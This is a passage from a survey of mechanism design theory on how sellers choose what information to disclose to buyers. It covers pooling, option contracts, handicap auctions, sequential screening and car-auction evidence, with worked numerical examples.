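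Revenue is linear in each of W and X when the other is fixed. When information is fixed, only X is left to choose, and the solution is Myerson's. The seller irons the revenue curve (1 − t)·W(t), and under regularity she does no pooling.

Now suppose instead that the allocation is fixed and efficient, so that X = Q, and the seller chooses only the information. She again irons a curve, but this time it is

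e(t) = ∫ₜ¹ (Q(s) − Q(t)) ds,

the total extra quality that buyers above rank t get compared with the buyer at t. The distribution of values does not appear in it, so the ranks that she should pool depend only on the qualities. If all goods are identical, for example, an efficient allocation gives everyone the same thing, and the seller can charge only what the least enthusiastic buyer will pay. She then does best to disclose nothing, so that all estimates are equal. If a few goods are far better than the rest, she may do best to disclose everything, because getting those goods to the right buyers is worth the rent. The dividing line is the hazard rate of the quality distribution, which is the density of goods at a given quality divided by the share of goods that are at least that good. Where it rises with quality, no disclosure is best, and where it falls, full disclosure is.

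The best answer to each of these problems can therefore be one with no pooling. But Bergemann and colleagues prove that when the seller chooses W and X together, the best design never gives buyers exact information over any interval of ranks.

To see why, suppose the seller discloses exact values and sells different qualities over a narrow range of ranks of width ε. She first gives everyone in the range the average quality in that range, without changing what they know. Her loss is at most ε times the standard deviation of virtual values within the range times the standard deviation of qualities. All three factors shrink with ε, so the loss is of order ε³.

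Next she pools the information too. Buyers in the range now share one estimate, so she can price the step up to their quality at their average value instead of the lowest value among them. If the range starts at rank t₁ and the bars denote averages within it, she gains

(V̄ − V(t₁))·(Q̄ − Q(t₁))·(1 − t₁).

The first two factors shrink with ε, but the last does not, because everyone above t₁ pays the higher price for that step. The gain is of order ε², so it exceeds the loss when the range is narrow enough. For example, if values and qualities are both uniform on [0,1], pooling the ranks from 0.5 to 0.6 produces a loss of about 0.00017 and a gain of 0.00125.

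### Short menus

In *Screening with Persuasion* (2025), Bergemann, Heumann and Morris extend the argument to a seller who makes goods of different qualities at a cost, as in Mussa and Rosen's 1978 model of a monopolist's product line. In that model, buyers know their values, and the seller typically offers a continuous range of qualities. When she also controls what buyers learn, the best menu always has finitely many items, even if there is a continuum of values. She uses one signal for each item, plus one more if she excludes any buyers. An online shop could therefore show everyone the same menu and send each buyer's signal as a recommendation of which item to choose.

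The seller earns more by selling two qualities separately only if they differ enough. Suppose half the buyers value each unit of quality at 1 and half at 2, while half the goods have quality 3 and half have quality 5. If buyers are informed, she can sell the qualities separately by charging 3 for the lower and 7 for the higher, for average revenue of 5. If she instead hides both the buyers' values and the goods' qualities, each buyer will pay the average value times the average quality, or 1.5·4 = 6. When the lower quality is 1 instead of 3, separate sales still earn 5 but pooling earns only 4.5.

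This reasoning implies that each step up in quality on the seller's best menu must be larger than the one before. If her goods range in quality from q_l to q_h, the menu must have fewer than q_h/q_l items. She therefore sells a single item when her best good is at most twice as good as her worst. Bergemann and colleagues cite AT&T's hot-spot plans of 3, 15 and 50 gigabytes as an example of such a menu, although a phone company could have many other reasons for choosing those sizes.

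The ε argument needs a continuum of values, but pooling often raises profit even with only a few. If there are at least five values, equally spaced and equally likely, and the virtual values are all positive, merging the lowest two is more profitable than full disclosure. For unequal probabilities, *Screening with Persuasion* measures the variety of values by entropy, which is higher when there are more values and their probabilities are more even. If the values are equally spaced, some pooling is optimal whenever their entropy exceeds log₂ 9 bits, the entropy of nine equally likely values.

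In many standard cases, the seller needs to offer only one item. This holds whenever marginal cost is convex in quality and the density of values is concave wherever it is decreasing. One example is uniform values with a production cost of q²/2. If buyers know their values, the seller offers every quality from 0 to 1 and earns about 0.083. If she controls the information, she tells each buyer only whether his value exceeds 1/3 and sells those above it a single good of quality 2/3 for 4/9. She earns about 0.148, out of a full surplus of 0.167.

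The condition excludes distributions with long upper tails, where separating the buyers who value the product most from the rest can be profitable. *Learning to Price with Persuasion* (2026) notes that even the best posted price for a product of a single quality can earn a vanishingly small share of the revenue from a menu.

This view also assumes that buyers agree on which goods are better and differ only in how much they will pay for quality. If they instead differ in which variety they prefer, but all place the same value on their favorite, the seller should disclose everything, because she can then capture the full surplus by selling each buyer his favorite at the same price. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that film recommendations on a streaming service resemble this case, while tiered memberships are closer to their own model.

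### Finding the best design and settling for a good one

Because revenue depends on the product of the information and the allocation, the joint problem can have several local maxima. In the example with values 1 and 2, informing only the first bidder earns as much as informing only the second, and both earn more than any of the symmetric designs above. A search that improves a design step by step can therefore stop at a local maximum that is not the best design.

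*Algorithmic Information Disclosure in Optimal Auctions* proves that computing the best joint design is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every case unless P = NP. By contrast, an algorithm can solve Myerson's problem efficiently once the information is fixed. The hardness result holds even if each bidder has only three possible values. In the proof, one of the three is zero, which the seller can always disclose, so for each bidder she only has to decide whether to pool the other two. With n bidders, there are 2ⁿ combinations. The proof uses values for which finding the best combination would solve a known hard problem, deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum.

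A near-optimal design is easier to find than an optimal one. For any fixed ε > 0, the paper gives an algorithm that finds a design earning at least 1 − ε of the maximum revenue. Its running time is polynomial in the number of bidders and values, but rises sharply as ε shrinks. The algorithm uses the fact that deterministic monotone partitions are enough, rounds the virtual values they produce, and adds bidders one at a time. At each step it records only the distribution of the highest virtual value so far, which keeps the number of cases manageable.

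A much simpler design guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the full surplus. The seller computes the probability qᵢ that bidder i has the highest value, and tells him only whether his value is in the top fraction qᵢ of its distribution. Let bᵢ be his expected value given that it is. The seller then approaches the bidders in descending order of bᵢ and offers each the object at price bᵢ.

The full surplus cannot exceed the sum of the qᵢ·bᵢ, since bidder i wins with probability qᵢ in an efficient allocation and his value when he wins averages at most bᵢ. The seller would earn this sum if exactly one bidder always received good news, but the signals are independent, so sometimes several bidders do and sometimes none does. With n identical bidders, each gets good news with probability 1/n, and the object goes unsold with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is 1/4 for two bidders and rises towards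 1/e as n grows. The paper uses a general result about independent and correlated sets to show that the loss is never larger when bidders differ.

No such guarantee exists when buyers' information is fixed. Suppose there is one buyer, whose value is at least v with probability 1/v for every v from 1 to 1,000. If he knows his value, the seller's expected revenue is 1 at every price in that range, although the buyer's average value is about 7.9. If he doesn't know it, the seller charges about 7.9 and takes the full surplus. The ratio between these two revenues grows without bound as the upper limit rises.

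### Second-price auctions

Many sellers choose what to disclose but use a standard auction. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions* (Bergemann, Heumann and colleagues, 2022) studies a second-price auction without a reserve, in which the seller must use the same disclosure policy for every bidder. Its main application is online advertising, where a publisher decides how much of what it knows about a viewer to share with advertisers. The best policy reveals low values exactly and pools all values above a cut-off. A bidder with a low value can win only against rivals with similar values, so he keeps little rent even under full disclosure. A bidder with a high value usually wins by a wide margin, and pooling makes it more likely that the second-highest bid equals his own.

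The cut-off depends only on the number of bidders. Let q be the fraction of values below it, and let

S(q) = N·q^(N−1)·(1 − q) + q^N

be the probability that the second-highest bidder's rank is at most q. Write v for the value at the cut-off and m for the average value above it. If the seller lowers the cut-off slightly, by dq, the second-highest bidder joins the pool with probability S′(q)·dq and raises his bid from v to m. With probability 1 − S(q) he was already in the pool, and his bid falls by (m − v)·dq/(1 − q) because the pool now includes lower values. At the best cut-off the two effects balance:

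S′(q)·(1 − q) = 1 − S(q).

The difference m − v cancels, so the equation does not depend on the distribution of values. For three bidders, it reduces to 6q = 1 + 2q, so q = 1/4 and the seller pools the top three-quarters of values. If values are uniform on [0,1], she earns about 0.553, compared with 0.5 from disclosing either everything or nothing.

With two bidders, the seller does best to disclose nothing. As the number of bidders grows, the pool covers a smaller fraction of values, but the expected number of bidders in it hardly changes, rising from 2 with two bidders to 2.25 with three and then falling slowly towards about 1.79. The seller needs two bidders in the pool for the price to reach the pooled bid, and any more would only make her less likely to pick the one with the highest value. The fraction of values in the pool depends on the number of bidders and not on the distribution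 of values, while the reverse is true of the best reserve price.

If the auction has a reserve price, the seller may add a second pool around it, so that some bidders whose true values are just below the reserve are willing to bid it. Depending on the distribution of values, pooling can add nothing to revenue or multiply it many times. With many bidders, pooling remains valuable only if very high values are common enough.

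The theorem that exact information is never best over any interval applies when the seller also designs the auction. In a second-price auction, revealing low values exactly can be best, because a bidder just above a pool pays only the pooled bid if his strongest rival is in the pool, although he would pay more to be sure of winning. A seller who designs the auction can charge him more, which makes pooling profitable at low values as well. In the survey's running example, read as an auction with five bidders, the best symmetric joint design has only two signals, high and low. With a plain second-price auction, the seller instead reveals roughly the lowest 60 percent of values exactly and pools the rest.

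### Evidence from car auctions

The best field evidence on free disclosure comes from wholesale auctions where dealers buy used cars. In a large experiment, Tadelis and Zettelmeyer (2015, *Information Disclosure as a Matching Mechanism*) disclosed quality information for randomly chosen cars and withheld it for others. In weeks 21 to 29 alone, bidders could see condition reports for 2,528 inspected cars but not for another 2,374 (Tadelis and Zettelmeyer 2014, online appendix).

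Disclosure increased competition and revenue whether the news was good or bad. Tadelis and Zettelmeyer's explanation is that dealers all agree on which cars are in better condition, but some specialise in cheap cars and others in good ones. A poor report attracts dealers who want cheap cars, and they then bid against each other. The effect of bad news would be hard to explain if a report raised or lowered every dealer's estimate by the same amount.

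The experiment is good evidence that information improves matching and that the improvement can outweigh the extra rent. This is consistent with the case for pooling, since the same theory predicts that disclosure beats silence when enough bidders compete. But the experiment doesn't test that case, because it compared a report with no report, and the best policy in the theory is something in between, such as a report that distinguishes among the worst cars but groups the better ones. The buyers were also professionals who probably already knew a good deal about the cars, while buyers in the theory start with no private information.

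Cho, Paarsch and Rust (2012) also studied car auctions, using data from a large seller that had tried different formats. They found that average revenue was significantly higher in open ascending auctions than in an online format that revealed less to bidders, and they interpret this as support for Milgrom and Weber's linkage principle. That principle assumes that bidders' information is correlated. New information then tends to move all bidders' estimates in the same direction, so it does less to separate those estimates than it does in models with independent values.

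## The view that buyers should learn everything and pay before they learn it

In the models that favour coarse signals, the seller gives information away before she collects any money. Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, reverse the order. Their buyers sign a contract based on rough private estimates of their values. The seller then releases further information, which only the buyers see. Under certain assumptions, she earns the most by releasing all of it.

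One of their examples is the seller of a company who can show bidders her client list but does not know how well those clients suit each bidder's business. With broadcast rights for a future sports event, information arrives on its own as the event approaches, and the seller decides how long to wait before selling.

### Why a plain entry fee is not enough

If buyers know nothing about their values at the start, the seller only needs to charge for admission. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions* (Eső and Szentes, 2002), the first version of the paper, describes two buyers in this position. The seller charges each a fee, lets both learn their values, and runs a second-price auction without a reserve. Each buyer can expect to gain half the average gap between the higher and the lower value. If values are uniform on [0,1], that gain is 1/6, so the seller can charge each buyer 1/6. She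 collects 1/3 in fees and 1/3 in the auction, for the full surplus of 2/3. The best design without advance payments earned 0.625. In 1968, Harold Demsetz had proposed a similar scheme for natural monopolies, in which the regulator sells the right to all future profits in advance.

The fee takes all of the buyers' expected profit because both buyers expect the same profit when they pay it. Once buyers have private estimates, they expect different profits. Suppose a single buyer has value v + z and knows v, which is uniform on [0,1]. The seller can let him learn z, which is independent of v and uniform on [−1,1], but she cannot see it herself. For instance, a car buyer might know a car's make, age and mileage but not its colour. The seller's cost is zero, and a negative value means the buyer would rather not have the good.

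If type v could have the good for free after learning z, he would take it whenever v + z is positive, so his expected gain would be (1 + v)²/4. The average over types is 7/12, which is the full surplus, but the gain ranges from 1/4 for the lowest type to 1 for the highest. With a fee of 1/4, everyone pays and all but the lowest type keep some rent. With a higher fee, the lower types refuse to pay. The best single fee is 4/9, which types below 1/3 refuse, and it earns 8/27, or about 0.296. If the seller knew v, she could charge each type his own expected gain and take the full 7/12 without seeing z.

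### Separating what is new to the buyer

In this example the seller's information is independent of the buyer's, but usually the two are related, since a buyer with a favourable estimate also expects favourable test results. Eső and Szentes therefore isolate the part of the test result that the buyer could not have predicted.

Let V be the buyer's true value and H_v its distribution given type v. Define the shock as

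s = H_v(V),

the percentile at which the true value falls among the values that type v thought possible. Whatever the type, the probability that s is at most y is

Pr(V ≤ H_v⁻¹(y)) = H_v(H_v⁻¹(y)) = y.

The shock is therefore uniform on [0,1] for every type, so it is independent of the type. For example, suppose a buyer of type v thinks his value is uniform between v and 1, and then learns that it is 0.6. This is the 60th percentile for type 0, slightly better than he expected, but the 20th percentile for type 0.5, worse than he expected.

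A buyer who knows his type can work out V from s or s from V, so he does not care which of them the seller shows him. We write u(v, s) for the value of type v after shock s. In the car example, the shock is z on a different scale, so we can use z itself.

### A hypothetical seller who sees the shock

A seller who commits to a mechanism and then observes the shock, but not the buyer's type, can do at least as well as one who releases the shock without seeing it, because she can ignore what she sees. Her problem is also much easier, since the buyer has only his type to report.

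Myerson's calculation carries over. If type v gets the good with probability X(v, s) after shock s, his payoff rises with his type at the rate E[u₁(v, s)·X(v, s)], where u₁ is the derivative of u with respect to v and the average is over shocks. The hypothetical seller therefore maximises the average of X multiplied by the adjusted virtual value,

W(v, s) = u(v, s) − u₁(v, s)·(1 − F(v))/f(v).

She sells when W is positive, and if there are several buyers, she sells to the one with the highest W.

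The new factor, u₁, measures how much the buyer's early knowledge matters to his final value. In Eső and Szentes's example with normally distributed values, the true value has precision τ₀ (the inverse of its variance), the buyer's initial signal has precision τ, and u₁ is the constant τ/(τ₀ + τ). If the signal is very imprecise, u₁ is near zero, so the seller deducts almost nothing and sells almost every time the value exceeds her cost. As τ approaches zero, her mechanism approaches the plain entry fee.

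In the car example, u₁ = 1 and W = v + z − (1 − v) = 2v + z − 1. A seller who saw z could announce it and charge (1 + z)/2. Types above (1 − z)/2 would buy, so revenue would be (1 + z)²/4, which averages 1/3 over z.

### The theorem and the option contracts

Eső and Szentes prove that the real seller, who can release the shock but not see it, can sell in exactly the same cases and earn the same revenue as the hypothetical seller who sees it. No partial release of the shock can beat the hypothetical seller, so releasing everything is optimal. This reasoning covers only policies that reveal or blur the shock. Guo and colleagues point out that Li and Shi found full release suboptimal for a seller who can also blur the original information.

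With one buyer, the seller can reach this outcome by offering a menu of option contracts that pair different advance fees with different strike prices. In the car example, the hypothetical seller sells to type v when v + z is at least 1 − v, so the strike price for type v must be 1 − v. The buyer then buys when z ≥ 1 − 2v, which has probability v.

The fees must lead each type to pick the strike price meant for him. A slightly lower strike price saves the buyer the difference whenever he buys, so the reduction is worth its size times the probability v that he buys. The fee must therefore rise with the type at rate v, and since it is zero for the lowest type, it equals v²/2. The lowest type pays no fee for the right to buy at 1, type 1/2 pays 1/8 for the right to buy at 1/2, and the highest type pays 1/2 and can then have the good for free.

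To check incentive compatibility, suppose type v takes the contract meant for type w. He buys when v + z ≥ 1 − w and expects

(v + w)²/4 − w²/2.

If the buyer reports v honestly, his expected payoff is v² − v²/2 = v²/2. This exceeds his expected payoff from reporting w by (v − w)²/4, so any misreport leaves him worse off. His honest payoff is never negative, so he participates. He must also be unable to reclaim the fee after learning z.

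The seller collects an average of 1/6 in fees and ∫₀¹ v(1 − v) dv = 1/6 in strike prices, or 1/3 in total. The table compares this with other ways of selling to the same buyer.

| What the seller does | Revenue | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Releases nothing and charges 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Releases z for free, then charges 3/4 | 0.281 | 0.161 |
| Charges 4/9 for entry, releases z, then gives the good away | 0.296 | 0.173 |
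| Sells one option with a fee of 0.16 and a strike price of 0.4, then releases z | 0.320 | 0.171 |
| Sells the full menu of options, then releases z | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| Full surplus | 0.583 | |

The exact revenues in the first two rows are 1/4 and 9/32. The fourth row gives the most the seller can earn with a single option, which is 96 percent of the optimum. Most of the gain in this example therefore comes from charging before the release rather than from tailoring the contract to the type.

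Eső and Szentes warn against reading the fee as the price of the information, because the information's value to a buyer depends on the terms on which he can later buy. In the car example, the highest type pays the largest fee in return for a strike price of zero. He always buys at that price, so learning z never changes his decision.

Option contracts of this kind appeared earlier in Courty and Li's *Sequential Screening* (1998). In their model, a monopolist faces a consumer who knows the distribution of his valuation but learns the valuation itself only later. The consumer first chooses a contract and then, once he knows his valuation, chooses between consuming the good and taking a refund. A deterministic mechanism in this model is a menu of refund contracts, each with an advance payment and a refund if the consumer does not use the good.

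A refund contract is equivalent to an option contract. Paying 5/8 now with a refund of 1/2 is the same as paying 1/8 now and 1/2 on purchase. Written as refund contracts, the car buyer's menu runs from a price of 1 with a full refund, for the lowest type, to a price of 1/2 with no refund, for the highest. Airline passengers face a similar choice between cheap nonrefundable tickets and more expensive refundable ones. Courty and Li's consumer learns his valuation whatever the seller does, whereas Eső and Szentes let the seller decide whether buyers learn and allow several buyers to compete.

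### Where the remaining rent comes from

Under the option menu, a buyer of type v has an expected gain of v²/2. He would get the same from the hypothetical seller, who sees z. She charges (1 + z)/2, so he gains v − (1 − z)/2 if he buys and nothing if he doesn't, which averages to v²/2 over all shocks. The buyer therefore earns nothing extra from being the only one who sees z. A seller who knew v would leave him nothing, so his whole rent comes from what he knew at the start.

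The buyer can still benefit from the release. If the seller released nothing and charged 1/2, type v would get the larger of v − 1/2 and zero. Every type below the highest does better under the option menu. The release makes trade more valuable and lets low types buy in some cases. Higher types must then receive more rent, because they could pretend to be lower ones. Eső and Szentes show only that the rent is no larger than it would be if the seller could see the shock.

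The seller also does not capture the full surplus. She earns 1/3, the buyer keeps 1/6, and the remaining 1/12 is lost because buyers refuse the good when they value it above zero but below the strike price. As in Myerson's model, she accepts this loss to limit the rent of higher types.

### Why lying twice does not pay

The real seller has to rule out more lies than the hypothetical one, because a buyer who misreports his type can also misreport the shock. Suppose type v has claimed to be type w and then learns that his value is V. From then on his payoffs are the same as those of an honest type w with value V, so the same report is best for both. Eső and Szentes show that he would therefore correct his lie by reporting the shock that would give type w the value V, which leaves the seller with the right value but the wrong type. With an option contract he does this without reporting a shock,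 by buying whenever V is above the strike price.

The correction gives the buyer an advantage he would not have against the hypothetical seller. Suppose type v in the car example claims to be type v − ε. If he could not correct the lie, he would get the good at exactly the shocks where type v − ε gets it. By correcting it, he also buys over a further range of shocks of width ε. The shock falls in this range with probability ε/2, and his average gain there is ε/2, so the correction is worth ε²/4.

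This is negligible for a small lie, because the rent changes in proportion to ε. The buyer's payoff must therefore rise with his type at the same rate as under the hypothetical seller. If both sellers also sell in the same cases, they leave the buyer the same rent and earn the same revenue.

The last step is to rule out large lies. In the car example, a buyer who lies by ε and doesn't correct the lie loses ε²/2. Correcting it recovers half of this, so he still loses ε²/4. In general, large lies are unprofitable if, among buyers with the same final value, a higher type is at least as likely to get the good. If a buyer understates his type and then corrects the lie, his reports together give his true final value, but he has no better chance of getting the good than if he had told the truth.

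### The assumptions

Eső and Szentes use several assumptions to guarantee this ranking. The hazard rate f/(1 − F) of the type distribution must never fall, and a higher type must make higher values more likely. A good shock must add no more to a high type's value than to a low type's. If the type rises while the shock falls just enough to keep the value constant, the marginal effect of the type on the value must not increase. With several buyers, each buyer's type and signal must also be independent of the others', which rules out the bets that Cremer and McLean use.

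The condition on the hazard rate is stronger than Myerson's regularity. In the additive case, type v's strike price is (1 − F(v))/f(v). If this fraction rises over some range of types, but more slowly than v, virtual values still increase, so the hypothetical seller has no difficulty. But the real seller would have to sell higher types in that range an option with a higher strike price. Those types buy more often than lower types, so they care more about a low strike price, and no schedule of fees will get them to choose the higher one. Eső and Szentes note that the seller may then be unable to match the hypothetical revenue.

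The other conditions are also restrictive. Ball and Pekkarinen (2024), in *On Regularity and Normalization in Sequential Screening*, show that the 2007 assumptions exclude values with a common bounded support. For example, they would exclude a model in which every type thinks the value lies between 0 and 100 and types differ only in the odds they assign to values in that range. Whether the assumptions hold can also depend on how one labels the types. The car example avoids the restriction on common support because the range of possible values moves with v, and because the 2002 version allows an additive shock with any range.

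However, the assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose again that the buyer thinks his value is uniform between v and 1, and that types are distributed so that the overall probability of a value below x is x². This violates the last of the conditions on values. The adjusted virtual value is (3V − 1)/2, so the hypothetical seller sells whenever the value exceeds 1/3, whatever the type. The real seller can match her with a single contract, a fee of 2/9 and a strike price of 1/3, which earns 14/27, or about 0.519. Releasing nothing earns 0.5, and releasing the value for free earns only about 0.385. The seller should therefore release everything if she can charge first, but nothing if her only alternative is to release everything for free.

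### The handicap auction

With several buyers, the seller replaces the option menu with what Eső and Szentes call a handicap auction. In the first round, each buyer privately chooses a price premium from a menu and pays a fee for it. Smaller premiums have higher fees. The seller then releases her information to each buyer. In the second round, the buyers compete in a second-price auction with a reserve of zero, and the winner pays the second-highest bid plus his premium, or just his premium if no other bid is positive.

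In the second round, it is optimal for a buyer with value V and premium p to bid V − p. When u₁ is constant, the optimal menu leads type v to choose a premium of u₁·(1 − F(v))/f(v). His bid then equals his adjusted virtual value, so the highest bidder is the buyer the hypothetical seller would sell to. With only one buyer, the second-highest bid is always zero and the premium becomes a strike price.

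Suppose two buyers have values of the form v + z, as above. The first has v = 0.9 and chooses a premium of 0.1. The second has v = 0.3 and chooses a premium of 0.7. The first then learns that his value is 0.7 and bids 0.6, while the second learns that his is 0.8 and bids 0.1. The first buyer wins and pays 0.2 in addition to his fee, although the second values the good more. Myerson's auction never sells to the buyer with the lower value when buyers are alike at the outset. The optimal design here sometimes does, because high types would have no reason to pay for small premiums if they had no advantage in the second round.

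With two such buyers, the handicap auction earns about 0.567 on average. If the seller used Myerson's auction instead, it would earn 0.417 by releasing no information and 0.494 by releasing all of it for free. The full surplus is 0.883.

Competition also lowers the fees. In Eső and Szentes's example, types are uniform on [0,1] and shocks follow a logistic distribution. A single buyer pays about 0.31 for a strike price of 1 and about 0.81 for a strike price of zero. As the number of buyers grows, the fee schedule shifts down and flattens, because each buyer is less likely to win and so expects to gain less from learning his value.

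As evidence that such mechanisms are practical, they cite the options film producers buy on sequels, and Peru's privatisation of the Antamina mine, in which bids included payments that depended on further exploration.

### The irrelevance theorem

Eső and Szentes (2017), in *Dynamic contracting*, extend the result to contracts that last many periods. An agent learns his initial type, signs a contract with a principal, and then receives new private information each period. He may also take actions the principal cannot see. As before, one can replace each period's information with its percentile given everything that came earlier, which turns the new information into a series of independent shocks.

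They prove that if the principal can implement a rule for decisions and actions, it costs her no more expected rent than it would if she, too, could see every shock after the first period. The proof uses only one kind of lie, in which the agent misreports his initial type, reports every later shock honestly, and chooses his actions so that nothing the principal observes gives him away. This may not be his best lie, but he could use it whether or not the principal sees the shocks, so it must be unprofitable in both cases. This determines how his payoff changes with his initial type, and the change is the same in both cases.

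The theorem suggests solving such problems by first finding the best decision rule for the easier case in which the principal sees the later shocks, and then checking whether she can still implement it when she does not see them. The check is needed because a principal who sees the shocks can implement more rules. If types follow a Markov process and payoffs satisfy some further conditions, she can implement any rule under which decisions rise with the agent's type in each period. Eső and Szentes acknowledge, citing Battaglini and Lamba, that the conditions under which the best rule has this property can be quite strong.

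In one application, an investor hires an adviser whose ability changes gradually and who chooses how hard to work. The investor sees only a noisy measure of the return. She distorts the amount she invests to reduce the rent the adviser earns from his initial ability. These distortions fade as his initial ability becomes less relevant to his current one.

### When types have gaps between them

The argument that correcting a lie is worth only ε²/4 requires types to be close enough together that ε can be arbitrarily small. With only a few types, a buyer who imitates the next lower type tells a large lie, and correcting it is worth a significant amount.

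Suppose v is either 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and z is still uniform on [−1,1]. The hypothetical seller always sells to the high type, and sells to the low type only when z is positive. If the high type claimed to be low, he would get the good half the time and value it at 1/2 more than the low type does, so the seller must leave him a rent of 1/4. She earns 5/8 on average.

A seller who releases z without seeing it can sell in the same cases by offering the low type an option with a fee of 1/4 and a strike price of 1/2. But if the high type takes this option, he buys whenever z is above −1/2, not only when it is positive. He gains 9/16 − 1/4 = 5/16, which is 1/16 more than before. The seller has to leave him this larger rent, so her revenue falls to 19/32. No other menu earns more if she releases z in full.

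Krähmer and Strausz identify this failure in *Ex post information rents in sequential screening* (2015). When the agent's initial information is discrete, the principal has to pay him an additional rent to stop him from coordinating his lies about what he knew at first and what he learned later. This additional rent is zero in models with a continuum of types. Eső and Szentes (2017) accept the point in a footnote, noting that their derivation needs types to form a connected range.

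The loss is small when types are close together. In this additive example, if n equal steps separate the lowest type, 0, from the highest type, 1, each step adds at most 1/(4n²) to the highest type's rent. The total is therefore at most 1/(4n), or 0.025 with ten steps.

Krähmer and Strausz conclude that full disclosure is generally suboptimal when types are discrete. In the two-type example, the seller can do better by telling the buyer only whether z is positive. She lets him either pay 3/4 for the good at once, whatever z is, or wait for the news and then decide whether to buy at 1. The low type waits and buys if the news is good, since his expected value is then exactly 1. The high type gains 1/4 either way, so he is willing to pay at once. Revenue is 5/8 again. The coarser signal works because a high type who waits can no longer tell when z is between −1/2 and 0, which is when the second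 lie would have been profitable.

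## The view that different buyers should learn different amounts

Krähmer and Strausz's coarse signal helps a seller whose buyers fall into a few distinct types, but the benefit fades as the types get closer together. Li and Shi found another reason to withhold information, and theirs also applies to a continuum of types. Their seller, like Eső and Szentes's, can charge in advance. She offers a menu of contracts, and the contract a buyer chooses also determines how much he will learn. Li and Shi prove that some such menu earns more than full disclosure. Their real examples of tailored information include online clothing clubs that sell personal style advice by subscription, and start-ups that give some investors a board seat and the access that comes with it.

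### Raising the strike price without losing sales

Suppose there are two types, low and high, whose values have distributions F_L and F_H. For every x, the high type is no more likely than the low type to have a value of x or less, so F_H(x) ≤ F_L(x). Under full disclosure, the low type's option contract has a strike price of p, so he buys whenever his value exceeds p.

The seller would like to charge the low type less in advance and a higher strike price when he buys. The high type would buy more often under the same contract, so this change would make the low type's contract less attractive to the high type. But if the low type knows his exact value, raising the strike price above p also loses sales, because he stops buying when his value is just above p.

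In Li and Shi's mechanism, the seller avoids this loss by telling anyone who chooses the low type's contract only whether his value exceeds p. She then raises the strike price to p + δ and cuts the fee by δ·(1 − F_L(p)).

If δ is small, a low type who hears that his value exceeds p still has an expected value above p + δ, so he buys in the same cases as before. He pays δ more with probability 1 − F_L(p), but the lower fee exactly offsets this, so his payoff is unchanged.

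A high type who took this contract would get the same cut in the fee, but he would pay the extra δ with the larger probability 1 − F_H(p). Imitating the low type is now worse for him by

δ·(1 − F_H(p)) − δ·(1 − F_L(p)) = δ·(F_L(p) − F_H(p)).

The seller can raise the high type's fee by this amount without tempting him to imitate the low type. The high type's rent falls by δ times the difference between the two types' chances of being below the threshold. The gains from trade are unchanged, so the seller receives everything the high type loses.

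She can keep raising δ until the strike price equals the low type's estimate after good news, when his fee reaches zero. If there are more than two types, she changes the lowest type's contract in the same way and raises all the other fees by the same amount, which gives the higher types no new reason to imitate one another.

### An example with two types

Let the two types be equally likely, with F_L(ω) = ω and F_H(ω) = ω² for values ω between 0 and 1. The seller's cost is 1/4. If the good changed hands whenever its value exceeded the cost, the gain from trade would be

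∫ (ω − 1/4) dω = 9/32 with the low type, and
∫ (ω − 1/4)·2ω dω = 27/64 with the high type,

where both integrals run from 1/4 to 1. The average is 45/128, so the full surplus is about 0.352.

If the seller discloses everything for free and posts a price p, she sells with probability 1 − (p + p²)/2. Her best price is about 0.651, which earns her 0.401 per sale with probability 0.462, for an expected profit of about 0.186. If she discloses nothing, the two types estimate their values at 1/2 and 2/3. She can then sell to everyone at 1/2 for a profit of 0.250, or only to the high type at 2/3 for an expected profit of about 0.208.

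Now let her disclose everything but sell option contracts first. She gives the high type a strike price of 1/4, so that he buys whenever his value exceeds her cost. If the low type's strike price is p, the high type could gain ∫ (ω − ω²) dω by imitating him, with the integral running from p to 1, and she must leave him this much rent. She therefore chooses p to maximise

∫ (ω − 1/4) dω − ∫ (ω − ω²) dω = ∫ (ω² − 1/4) dω,

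which gives p = 1/2. The low type pays a fee of 1/8 and buys half the time, for a profit of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4. The high type keeps a rent of 1/12, so the profit from him is 27/64 − 1/12, or about 0.339. The average is about 0.294.

Finally, suppose the low type learns only whether his value exceeds 1/2. If it does, he estimates it at 3/4, so the seller can raise the strike price by δ = 1/4. His fee falls by half as much, from 1/8 to zero. He now pays 3/4 half the time, and the profit from him is still 1/4. The high type's rent falls by (1/4)·(1/2 − 1/4) = 1/16, from 1/12 to 1/48.

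Calculating the rent directly gives the same answer. A high type who imitated the low type would hear good news with probability 3/4. His value would then average 7/9, so he would gain (3/4)·(7/9 − 3/4) = 1/48. The profit from the high type is therefore 27/64 − 1/48, or about 0.401, and the average profit rises to about 0.326.

| What the seller does | Profit | Low type's payoff | High type's payoff |
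|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses everything for free and charges 0.651 | 0.186 | 0.061 | 0.107 |
| Discloses nothing and charges 0.5 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Sells option contracts, then discloses everything | 0.294 | 0 | 0.083 |
| Tells the low type only whether his value exceeds 0.5 and charges him 0.75 | 0.326 | 0 | 0.021 |
| Full surplus | 0.352 | | |

### Testing the value and testing the shock

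This result seems to contradict Eső and Szentes, who proved that a seller who releases part of the shock (the percentile of the buyer's value given his type) can never earn more than a hypothetical seller who sees the shock. In the example, the hypothetical seller would sell to the low type at percentiles above about 0.47 and earn about 0.308, but the real seller earns 0.326 although she sees nothing.

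The explanation is that the seller tests the buyer's value rather than his shock. Suppose she instead told the low type whether his shock is above 1/2. His values are uniform, so he would learn the same thing as from a test of whether his value exceeds 1/2. But the high type's median value is about 0.71. If he imitated the low type, he would hear good news half the time, and his value would then average about 0.862. At a price of 3/4, he would gain (1/2)·(0.862 − 0.75), or about 0.056. When the test is of the value itself, he hears good news more often, but his average value after good news is lower, and he gains only 0.021.

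Li and Shi use "direct disclosure" for a policy that blurs the value and "orthogonal disclosure" for one that blurs the shock. Under orthogonal disclosure, every type who chooses a given contract has the same chance of good news. A high type who took the low type's contract would therefore pay the strike price no more often than the low type, so raising that price would not discourage imitation.

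The hypothetical seller cannot copy a test of the value either. For the low type, the value is above 1/2 when the shock is above 1/2, but for the high type the shock only has to be above 1/4. To work out the test's result from the shock, she would need to know the buyer's true type, and she has only his report. The real seller does not need to know the type, because her test measures the value directly.

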